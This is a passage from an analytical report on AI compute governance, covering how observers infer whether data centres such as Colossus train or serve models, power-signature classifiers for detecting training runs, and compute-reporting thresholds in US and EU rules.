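| Country with strict data rules and expensive power | Map, local law | 0.4 |
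| Backup generators for the whole site | Satellite images, air permits | 0.7 |
| Large batteries | Satellite images | 1.3 |

Except for very small sites, the signs easiest to see from above have likelihood ratios fairly close to 1. Suppose an observer starts from even odds and finds a remote campus of 500 megawatts with large batteries. The ratios multiply to 1.5 × 1 × 1.3, or about 2, so the probability of training rises only from 50% to 66%.

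The signs inside the building are more informative than those outside, but they often result from the same decision. A company that plans to do pretraining will probably order a fast network and suitable chips together. If each of these signs alone favors training by a factor of 4, multiplying the two factors to get 16 would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Training sites that serve customers

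Even when read correctly, physical signs show only what the builder intended. Colossus 1 had every sign of a training site. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* describes it as a training system with 200,000 GPUs "in a single interconnected cluster". TweakTown's *Elon Musk* quotes Musk as writing that its GPUs were training Grok while cloud providers handled the inference.

When Anthropic took over Colossus 1 to serve its subscribers, it expected access to the full capacity within the month. That would have left little time to rewire more than 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI lists the same computing capacity and power for February 2026 and for the day of the announcement in May.

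Colossus 2 also has outside tenants, even though SpaceX describes it as part of a training cluster. The users Epoch AI lists include Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers. Either company could be training models there, serving customers or doing both.

Such changes are easy because a network built for pretraining does no harm when the chips are serving customers, though the owner has paid for more fibre than that work needs. Anthropic's software for assigning work to different makers' chips makes switching easier still. Forlini reports that the software took years to build, lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier.

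Customer requests are the easiest work to move, since the software can send each one to any group of chips that holds a copy of the model. A pretraining run needs many well-matched chips at the same time, for weeks. Software like Anthropic's is therefore more likely to move inference to a training site than pretraining to an inference site. Moving work between generations of one company's chips is easier than moving it between chips from different suppliers. Gupta and Mugazambi write that code for Ironwood also runs on the new TPUs, because Google's compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, handles the differences between their networks.

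Developers have a good financial reason to keep their chips flexible. If demand for a service fell by half for eight hours every night (an invented figure), a sixth of its chip-hours would be free for experiments. Those chip-hours would go unused if the site could only run inference.

### Inference that is part of training

Reinforcement learning causes a more basic problem because much of it is inference. Generating attempts takes 50% to 80% of its time, according to Hu and colleagues. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as generation, so if the system trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for only about a quarter of the operations.

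The two shares differ because chips do arithmetic more slowly while they generate text. If scoring the attempts takes very little time, the figures imply that arithmetic is 3 to 12 times as slow during generation as during training. Waiting for memory probably causes a large part of this slowdown, and the 8i provides faster memory, so a developer that wanted to expand its reinforcement learning could sensibly order inference chips.

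A site can therefore do a lot of inference without serving any customers. If it spent a hypothetical 40% of its time on reinforcement learning and the rest on pretraining, generation would take 20% to 32% of its total time.

The same uncertainty applies to the fourth building at Colossus 2. Its chips may run Grok for its users or be rented to a tenant, but they could also generate attempts for a model that SpaceX is training in the other three buildings. The thinner network would be enough for this, since the chips would need only periodic copies of the updated model. In that case, an analyst could correctly leave those 200,000 GPUs out of an estimate for pretraining, but would have to include their work in the total for the whole run.

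## What a large chip purchase says about intent

A company that buys far more chips than before may want them for a larger final training run, for more experiments or to serve more customers. It may want them for other kinds of AI, such as recommender systems or self-driving cars. Or it may have no settled use for them yet, and want to secure its supply or rent them out. One order can serve several of these purposes, and the buyer can change its plans in the months between ordering the chips and switching them on. A purchase alone is therefore weak evidence of intent. Its timing, location and contract terms are better evidence, and so is what the buyer does afterwards.

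### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | Siting | Contracts | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger final run | One big batch, shortly before the run | One campus, one type of chip | Owned, or leased for years | A much larger model within about a year |
| More experiments | Steady additions | Several sites, often with older chips | Long and flexible | More releases, but no jump in the largest run |
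| Customer demand | After usage limits or price rises | Wherever chips are available | Fast delivery at a high price | Higher limits, and revenue that grows with the bill |
| Recommenders or driving | With a change to a product | The company's existing data centres | Owned | More viewing, advertising or driving, but no new language model |
| Securing supply | Before a need, a shortage or an export ban | Sites without power yet | Firm orders years ahead | Chips wait, then go to whichever team is short |
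| Renting out | When rental prices are high | Anywhere with power | Exit clauses | Outside tenants |

Customer demand is the easiest motive to document. Before Anthropic leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May 2026, it had imposed strict usage limits on developers and moved towards charging by usage, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, on the same day it announced the lease in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company's deals as a scramble to meet demand it had not expected.

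More experiments are the hardest explanation to confirm, because companies rarely announce them and can run them on almost any chips they have.

The total value of a contract can make a plan look much firmer than it is. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. But robonomics' *SpaceX*, an analysis of SpaceX's share-sale filing, quotes a clause that lets either side end the contract with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. Google is therefore committed to only about six months of payments, or $5.5 billion of the $30 billion.

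Those terms fit Google's explanation. In *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026), a spokesperson calls the deal "bridge capacity" to meet unexpectedly high demand for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI agent platform for businesses. If Google had wanted the chips for a long series of training runs, it would probably have asked for a guarantee that SpaceX could not take them back.

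Very long commitments can be just as uninformative about training. Forlini reports that Anthropic has signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that will start between 2028 and 2031. Nobody can know in 2026 which models Anthropic will be training by then. Such contracts show that the company expects to need a lot of computing, but not what it will use the computing for.

### Buying chips that may not be needed

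It can be sensible for a company to buy chips that it probably won't need. Suppose a chip costs *c* an hour to own, is worth *v* an hour if the company turns out to need it, and earns *r* an hour from a tenant if it doesn't. Buying the chip pays if the probability of needing it is at least:

*p* = (*c* − *r*) ÷ (*v* − *r*)

An H100e-hour cost about $1.30 on a long contract in 2025. A company that runs short might have to pay $4.50, roughly what Google pays SpaceX, so a chip it already has is worth $4.50 an hour when it needs one. If a spare chip would earn only half its cost, or $0.65 (an invented figure), then the break-even chance *p* is (1.30 − 0.65) ÷ (4.50 − 0.65), or 17%. The company should buy the chip even if it has only about a one-in-six chance of needing it.

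If a company can rent out a chip for at least what it costs, it should buy the chip whether or not it expects to need it. The market in 2026 was close to meeting this condition. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. In such a market, observers can learn very little about a company's own models from the number of chips it buys.

Chips lose value as better ones come out, and they earn nothing until they have power. Epoch AI notes that customers may try to secure future supply by buying chips they can't yet install, but that they can't afford to do so indefinitely. A company that leaves chips in storage for a year has probably run into delays, whatever it originally wanted them for.

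### Three readings of the build-out

Elon Musk argues most clearly that companies are building this capacity to train far stronger models. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), he said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, and that it would have about a 10% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence. In April 2026 he said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

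If a developer increases its training data in proportion to the parameters, doubling the parameters quadruples the computation. Going from 3 trillion parameters to 10 trillion would multiply the computation by about 11. Musk's plans would therefore need far more chips than earlier versions of Grok did. But with seven models in training, none of them could have used the whole site.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a different reason for the same ambition in Dwarkesh Patel's April 2024 interview, *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said Meta had first expected to need only modest AI to chat with users and help businesses. It then found that even a customer-service assistant has to work through problems in several steps, concluded that its products required general intelligence, and increased its investment.

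Statements like these are good evidence of what executives want but weaker evidence of how a company will divide its chips. Executives also have reason to sound ambitious when investors and recruits are listening.

A second view is that most of the new capacity is for inference and smaller experiments. OpenAI's spending supports this view. The company spent only about half of its 2025 computing budget on research and development, and final training runs were a small part of that category in 2024.

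The location of the chips is evidence against a plan for one vastly larger pretraining run. OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts covers many data centres, not a single training system. A developer planning such a run would have good reason to build one vastly larger site, because that would let it use almost any training method. The largest site in Epoch AI's November ranking of planned capacity will reach only about 2.3 gigawatts, and not until 2028. However, developers can link several sites, and reinforcement learning needs much less network capacity between them than pretraining does, so site size limits pretraining more than training as a whole.

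The third view is that capacity already exceeds what training runs use, so runs could grow quickly. Epoch AI makes a version of this argument about the whole industry. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, which left them room to take capacity from other users. If their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years.

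GPT-6 Astra probably used about 11% of OpenAI's fleet, while GPT-4.5 had used about 30%. If OpenAI went back to 30%, it could make its largest run 2.7 times as large without buying more chips. It could do this only once, and the gain would equal about eight months of growth at the rate that training compute for notable models has grown since 2010, which is 4.3-fold a year.

OpenAI would also have to take the extra chips from customers or experiments, and a company that has just signed expensive contracts to relieve a shortage will be reluctant to do that.

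The second and third views can both be right, because the second is about how developers use their chips now and the third is about how quickly that could change. The first view conflicts with the second on how much of the new capacity goes to the largest runs. If developers were buying chips mainly for those runs, the share of the fleet used for them should be rising. At OpenAI that share has fallen, which favours the second view, although two runs at one company are not much evidence.

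### Meta's order for Reels

Zuckerberg also told Patel how Meta came to have so many GPUs. Meta was changing Reels, its short-video service, and its news feeds to recommend posts from accounts that a user didn't follow. The number of posts the system could choose from for each user rose from thousands to hundreds of millions. Meta did not have enough GPUs for this, and the shortage slowed its efforts to catch up with TikTok.

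Zuckerberg decided never to be in that position again. He ordered enough GPUs for Reels and the feeds, then doubled the order to allow for something "on the horizon that we can't see yet". He expected it to involve training large models, but guessed they would be for recommending content.

Patel dated the purchases to 2022, and Zuckerberg did not correct him. Meta's share price was falling at the time, and investors were asking what the spending was for. Many blamed the metaverse, the company's unpopular project to build virtual worlds.

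Outside observers in late 2022 could have ruled out the metaverse as the main reason for Meta's increased spending. Meta's October 2022 results attributed almost all of the growth in capital spending planned for 2023 to AI capacity. The obvious use for that capacity was recommendation, since Meta was telling investors how important Reels had become. Observers could not have predicted Llama, Meta's later family of language models, because Zuckerberg did not have it in mind when he doubled the chip order. The best available forecast would have been that Meta would use the chips for recommendation and keep a large reserve.

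After the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, Meta set up a group to build leading language models. By April 2024 it had two clusters for training large models, each with up to 24,000 GPUs. Together they were at most 14% of the 350,000 GPUs that Meta expected to have by the end of the year. Recommender systems and inference used much of the rest, and even at the end of 2025 Meta's AI lab had only about half of the company's running chips.

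Meta's reserve of GPUs did not last long. Zuckerberg said that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was still improving after about 15 trillion tokens, but Meta stopped training it to free GPUs for other work, such as testing ideas for Llama 4. Someone who knew only the size of Meta's fleet would not have expected the company to be short of chips.

He gave this account after the fact, and it makes him look far-sighted. But he also said that the decision came from having been caught unprepared, and that admission makes his story more believable.

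Meta may now find another use for its chips. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites reports that Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years.

### SpaceX becomes a landlord

When xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 in 2024, observers correctly assumed that it was for training Grok. They misread SpaceX's decision in May 2026 to lease the whole site to Anthropic. DIGITIMES concluded that Musk had "abandoned frontier model competition". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, describes widespread talk that xAI was giving up on Grok, and calls it a misconception because xAI was keeping the larger Colossus 2 for its own work.

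That correction was soon outdated too. Willison added in June that Anthropic and Google had booked capacity at Colossus 2. Reflection then agreed to pay $150 million a month for GB300s there, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Robonomics estimated that Anthropic and Google alone had leased about 205,000 of the 550,000 GPUs then at the site.

SpaceX was still training its own models. Its share-sale filing, which Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May, describes Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that the company released Grok 4.6 in August. The release is only weak evidence against DIGITIMES' conclusion, because SpaceX could have trained the model before it signed the leases.

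Musk gave stronger evidence when he said, according to 凤凰网, that his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software SpaceX uses for training, reinforcement learning and inference. A company that had given up on building leading models would be unlikely to fund that work.

Grok 5 is late, though. Musk had planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, and in November he said it might need another two or three months. The leases may have slowed it by taking chips away, or the new software may have taken longer than expected. Public information doesn't show which mattered more.

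Several clues in May suggested that xAI was replacing an old training site, not abandoning training. One was the mixture of chips at Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also attributes the site's change of use to this mixture, and The Next Web adds that the site's network was ageing. xAI had published the mixture of chips long before the lease, so an observer could have predicted that Colossus 1 would be the first site to change use.

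Willison reports that xAI told customers the night before the announcement that it would shut down several older Grok models on 15 May. He asks whether xAI had been running them at Colossus 1. That would explain the short notice, but nobody has confirmed it.

None of these clues would have shown how large the rental business would become. At first SpaceX presented it as temporary. Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for a short lease. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in June the company told the US securities regulator it could easily give the chips to other customers or use them for its own models. This sounds as if SpaceX wanted to be able to use the chips for Grok, but it was also explaining why it had not published the contracts, and it had to argue that its business did not depend on them.

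Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the exit clause lets SpaceX take back its chips if it needs them for Grok, but also lets tenants leave if they find something cheaper.

By October, SpaceX had given up some of that freedom for more money. According to Cape Fear Advisors' description of Anthropic's filing, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. In June the figure was $1.25 billion. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so SpaceX can't take back any of these chips until April 2027 at the earliest.

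Prices give a rough idea of how many chips that involves. Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU:

$920 million ÷ 110,000 ≈ $8,400

If Anthropic pays the same price per GPU for its additional capacity, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 GPUs. One of the batches that Musk scheduled for Colossus 2 in the autumn is the same size, though this may be a coincidence. With the 325,000 GPUs in the June agreement, Anthropic would have about 545,000. Google has 110,000, and Reflection would have roughly 18,000 at the same price, which would bring the total for tenants to about 673,000.

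How much that leaves for Grok depends on how many chips SpaceX has running. If Musk meets his whole timetable, the two sites will have about 1.44 million GPUs and tenants will use 47% of them. If SpaceX has only about 814,000, the total implied by Epoch AI's late-November estimate and Musk's count for Colossus 1, tenants would use 83%. A delay in the new batches of chips could force SpaceX to choose between its customers and Grok.

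SpaceX's chip purchases have become much harder to interpret because the chips may be for a tenant. Anthropic is probably the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In November, Musk said that Anthropic could want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). An observer could reasonably have read an xAI order for 100,000 GPUs in 2024 as a plan to train Grok. The same order from SpaceX in late 2026 could just as well be for a tenant, which could use the chips for training or inference.

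### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the reverse case, because outsiders knew the size of a training run but disagreed about how many chips the company had. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days, and cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

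Some investors decided that leading models no longer needed large clusters, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value. Others suspected that DeepSeek was hiding its real hardware. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s.

The figure of 2,048 chips is believable, because it fits the model. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

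6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is 17% of its 8-bit peak, close to the 19% and 20% that Nvidia and Meta reported. If DeepSeek had secretly used several times as many chips for the same number of days, each would have run unusually slowly.

A fleet many times larger is believable too. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed, the fleet was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, and the V3 run would have used about 8% of it. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, and it reportedly shared the chips with its affiliate, the hedge fund High-Flyer.

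DeepSeek later disclosed some other uses of its chips. In March 2025 it said that serving its V3 and R1 models took about 1,800 H800s on average and about 2,200 at peak. At night, when fewer people used the models, it moved some of those chips to research and training. In September 2025 it acknowledged that it also owned A100s and had used them for experiments with smaller models.

A training run the size of V3's and peak customer demand would together have needed about 4,300 H800s, or 17% of the estimated fleet. Experiments and High-Flyer's trading could account for much of the rest, but the fleet estimate may also be too high.

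High-Flyer, a fund that used machine learning to pick shares, bought about 10,000 A100 GPUs around 2021, two years before it founded DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2023 that the main motive was curiosity, though many people suspected a hidden business reason. At the time, trading was the natural explanation. The best clue to another purpose was the size of the order, since very few Chinese companies of any kind had that many GPUs. The timing turned out to be valuable because the United States restricted exports of the A100 to China in October 2022.

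In January 2025, the most useful clue was DeepSeek's statement in the V3 report that the cost covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. An analyst who noticed this could have estimated the fleet without leaks. If DeepSeek's final run used 10% to 30% of its fleet, as OpenAI's largest runs seem to have done, 2,048 chips would imply a fleet of about 7,000 to 20,000 H100e. That is somewhat below SemiAnalysis's estimate, but much closer to it than either 2,048 or 50,000.

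## Checking what a running cluster does

A chip purchase shows at most what a company was planning. A running cluster also produces records of what it does, such as its power draw and the hours its chips work for each customer. Outsiders seldom see these records, but engineers have published enough of them to show what can and can't be learned from them. The most striking pattern is that power draw swings rapidly at sites that train large models.

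### Why training makes a site's power swing

The chips in a pretraining run work in lockstep, so their power rises and falls together. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power readings from a large training job on H100s in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). They found that a GPU can draw nearly its maximum power while it computes and little more than its idle power while it communicates. Power also dips when the system saves a copy of the model.

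In the 50,000-GPU example from Jensen and colleagues, each GPU's power falls by 560 watts when it stops computing, so the total falls by 28 megawatts. If the same chips were doing unrelated work, their ups and downs would mostly cancel out, and the typical variation would grow only with the square root of their number:

560 W × √50,000 ≈ 0.13 MW

In the H100 readings, most of the variation had a frequency of 0.2 to 3 hertz, or one cycle every 0.3 to 5 seconds. Utilities can detect such cycles from outside. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, that contained a swing about every 2.5 seconds. Dominion's engineers at first took it for a stability problem in the grid, and later traced it to the work data centres were doing.

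Some training cycles are much slower. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) reports on five recordings of training and inference jobs, in which training steps repeated every 10 to 13 seconds. Inference had its own peak at about 0.75 seconds, so a regular rhythm is not enough to show that a site is training a model. The rhythm may not even come from computing. Dominion once recorded an oscillation of nearly 15 hertz that lasted about two hours, and the site's owner confirmed that backup power equipment had caused it.

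### Telling training from inference automatically

Researchers have built classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled recordings how to label new ones. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from Nvidia GPUs' built-in monitoring, such as power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine types of GPU. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a GPU was training a model. On ordinary workloads, it was over 99% accurate even for a type of GPU it had not learned from, as long as it had learned from the other eight.

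This works partly because training takes more computation per token than inference, and partly because a training chip regularly updates the model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update was the most recognisable part of training. During an update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power draw briefly drops. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

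Probes on every chip would be impractical at a large site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore tried to detect training from a single meter for the whole facility. The difficulty is that a run's rhythm drifts, for example when a chip overheats and slows the others down. They borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a drifting tone:

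1. Cut five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. Measure how far each frequency stands out in each piece.
3. Find the path through the pieces that follows the strongest signal without large jumps in frequency.
4. Report training if the path's average score is above a threshold.

In tests where all the data was simulated, the method found at least 96% of training runs and raised false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a training run. The researchers drew on published measurements to simulate training but had to devise the inference simulation themselves.

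Accuracy figures also depend on which categories a classifier is built to separate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT system. It distinguished ten kinds of model architecture, not training from inference.

Still, these results are much stronger evidence than anything visible from above. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. The best physical signs of a training site have a ratio of about 4. But if only one GPU in 20 were training, the odds that a flagged GPU was training would be 32 to 19, so about 37% of the alarms would be false.

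### Who holds the records

| Holder | Typical records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or developer | Job logs, chip readings, power of each rack | Outsiders depend on its cooperation |
| Cloud provider | Number of chips rented, hours, type of network | Often has little view of the job itself |
| Utility | Power of the whole site | Can't tell which job caused a change |

The developer's job logs would settle most questions, but they are also the records it has most reason to keep private.

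A cloud provider knows less, but Heim and colleagues point out that it can infer something about use from the billing data it already has. A customer that rents a very large number of chips on a fast network is more likely than others to be training a large model.

Bills are even better for ruling out training runs. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. Even at the chip's full 8-bit speed, which no real job reaches, it would take 14 million. A customer that has rented fewer than 14 million H100-hours cannot have done a run of that size, unless it also used chips elsewhere. A larger bill is much weaker evidence that the customer did one, because developers use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs.

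Chip readings may be harder for a provider to get. According to Choukse and colleagues, most large cloud companies give customers direct access to the GPUs, so a provider that wants to run power-smoothing software on them needs the customer's help. The provider probably needs the same help to run some monitoring software.

Utilities have the most independent records. Many of their recorders report 30 or 60 times a second, fast enough to follow the rhythm of a training run. But Cheerla and Yogarathnam warn that a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical at the grid connection. The utility's data would also miss part of the power used by a site like Colossus 2, which generates much of its own electricity.

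A utility has one advantage over the owner of a single building, which is that it can compare sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose an index of how closely several sites' power moves together. If *N* sites vary by similar amounts and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, then:

index = (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *N*

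The index is 0.33 for three unrelated sites and 0.8 for three sites with a correlation of 0.7. A high value could be a sign of a training run spread over several sites, which no single meter would show. The researchers tested this only on a simulated grid. They also assumed that power rises for 10 to 30 seconds while chips communicate, whereas the H100 readings show it falling, usually in much shorter cycles. Whether power rises or falls hardly matters if it does so at all the sites at once, but the utility's one-second readings would miss much of a faster cycle.

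### Why laboratory accuracy may not carry over

A classifier can mislabel ordinary work even when the hardware stays the same. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a classifier to Gargiulo and Kulp's design. On a separate set of recordings from the same GPU and probe, it flagged all the ordinary prompt processing as training. Before answering, a model processes the whole prompt at once, which involves much heavier arithmetic than generating the answer one token at a time, so this step may look more like training.

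Kimpson also tested a method that learns only what a site's permitted work looks like and flags everything else. It raised very few false alarms when it learned from complete recordings of that work, but when the recordings left out prompt processing, it flagged every period of prompt processing. An operator that launched a new service would probably set off the same alarm without training a model.

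Large runs also differ from the laboratory ones in their timing. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete parameter update, but Llama 3 405B took about six seconds per step, so some five-second recordings of that run would have contained none. The facility-level method searches for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. If it were applied to the jobs described in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, it might miss the training, which has a cycle of 10 to 13 seconds, and flag the inference. Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector could also search for slower cycles, which would require longer stretches of data.

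The meter also has to be fast enough. In the simulation, the method needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, it found only 32% of training runs. According to Ardestani and colleagues, the power supplies in each rack at Meta average their readings over one second, and the system logs them every few seconds. Those records are good enough to protect circuit breakers, but an inspector using them would probably miss most of the rhythm.

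Operators are also removing the swings for reasons unrelated to inspection. Rapid swings can damage generators. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a utility group in the south-eastern United States, limits them to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. A regular swing of 28 megawatts would probably exceed that limit.

Meta's engineers wrote software that gives GPUs meaningless arithmetic to do when they would otherwise be waiting. This can draw almost 800 watts per GPU, and on a cluster-wide training job it removed the visible power pulses while reducing performance by less than 3%. Nvidia's GB200 has a similar built-in function that can keep a GPU's power above a chosen minimum. In simulations by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. Brief peaks can still go 10% above the rated power, so the power of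 a 100-megawatt job could swing by about 20 megawatts. Batteries can remove the remaining swings without wasting as much energy, but a meter between the batteries and the chips would still detect them.

As smoothing spreads, a steady power draw becomes weaker evidence against training. Suppose half of large training sites show a clear swing in power, compared with 5% of inference sites (both figures are invented). Seeing a swing would multiply the odds that a site is training by 10. Seeing none would multiply them by 50 ÷ 95, or about 0.5, which is not much stronger evidence than a satellite photograph provides.

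In simulations of mixed sites, the facility-level method could find a run that made up only a fifth of the AI load, but it could not determine which model a rhythm belonged to or how large the run was. Chip-level classifiers have the same weakness. Rahman and Tajdari tested theirs on groups of at most eight GPUs. If it found training on 12,500 groups of eight, that could mean one run on 100,000 GPUs or thousands of small experiments.

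None of these studies lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, so a classifier could label most of the chips correctly and still mislead an inspector about the site's purpose.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking whether the model's parameters in memory keep changing, a sign of training. They think this check could be feasible in less than three years. It might help detect reinforcement learning, because the machines that generate attempts repeatedly receive updated copies of the model. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about another proposed sign, the precision of a chip's arithmetic, because developers now use low precision for training as well as inference. Most of these methods become less reliable if an operator tries to disguise training.

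### Rules that treat a large cluster as a sign of training

A government can avoid some of these difficulties by requiring companies to report their hardware. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, did this for any cluster that met three conditions:

- The machines were in a single data centre.
- Links of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
- Their theoretical maximum speed was 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

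Companies also had to report models they trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster with exactly the threshold speed would take 29 days to do that many operations at 40% utilisation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was the Commerce Department's proposal to carry out the order. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains that companies would have had to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The proposal kept both operation counts but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the proposal.

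The best argument for a cluster rule is that it works before a training run starts, because the cluster has to exist first. Clusters are also hard to hide, and outsiders can check a company's report against permits and satellite images. The rule would give the government exact chip counts in place of outside estimates that are often wrong by 40%.

The main objection to the definition is that it measures what a cluster could do rather than what it is being used for. Colossus 1 would have met it both when it trained Grok and after Anthropic took it over to serve customers. The network condition would not have helped much to tell these uses apart, because it covers the speed of the links, not their number. The inference building at Colossus 2 has less than half the fibre of a training building, but it would still qualify if each link is fast enough. The definition also covers only machines in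 a single data centre, so a developer that spread a run over several smaller sites might have had no cluster to report.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, more than any known site had in 2023. The order did not specify a precision, and at 8-bit precision half as many H100s would be enough. With GB300s, 8-bit precision takes only 20,000 chips, or about 44 megawatts of IT power. Nearly every large AI data centre that opens now would meet the threshold, including many that will never host a large training run. A regulator could raise the threshold every year, but it would still measure capacity.

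In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) would like a definition that covers the clusters that matter for advanced AI and leaves out the vast majority of other computing. They treat the choice of hardware properties for that definition as an open research question. Companies can easily move inference onto training clusters, which suggests that no hardware specification will cleanly separate training from inference.

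### Rules that count a model's training

The laws now in place mostly count the operations that go into a model, wherever the developer does them.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (rescinded) | Clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links over 100 Gbit/s |
| | Models | 10^26 operations |
| Commerce proposal, 2024 (not final) | Clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links of at least 300 Gbit/s |
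| | Models | 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act | Models | 10^25 operations |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Models | 10^26 operations |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Models | 10^26 operations |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same measure in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill that covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The tenfold difference between the European threshold and those of the American states affects which models are covered. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below every threshold in the table. Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, exceeds only the European one. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26, exceeds them all.

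A rule that applies to models doesn't require anyone to decide whether a building is for training or inference. California's law counts computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The EU's law also counts the computation a developer uses to generate training data. The computation an inference chip does to produce attempts for reinforcement learning could therefore count towards a model's total, even though a classifier would not label it as training.

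The drawback is that only the developer knows the total. A regulator could prove that a declared total was too high if the developer had too few chip-hours to reach it, but spare chip-hours would not prove that the total was too low, because they could have gone to experiments and customers. Cluster reports would therefore be useful even under a model rule, since they would show inspectors which developers have enough hardware to cross the threshold and whose figures to examine.

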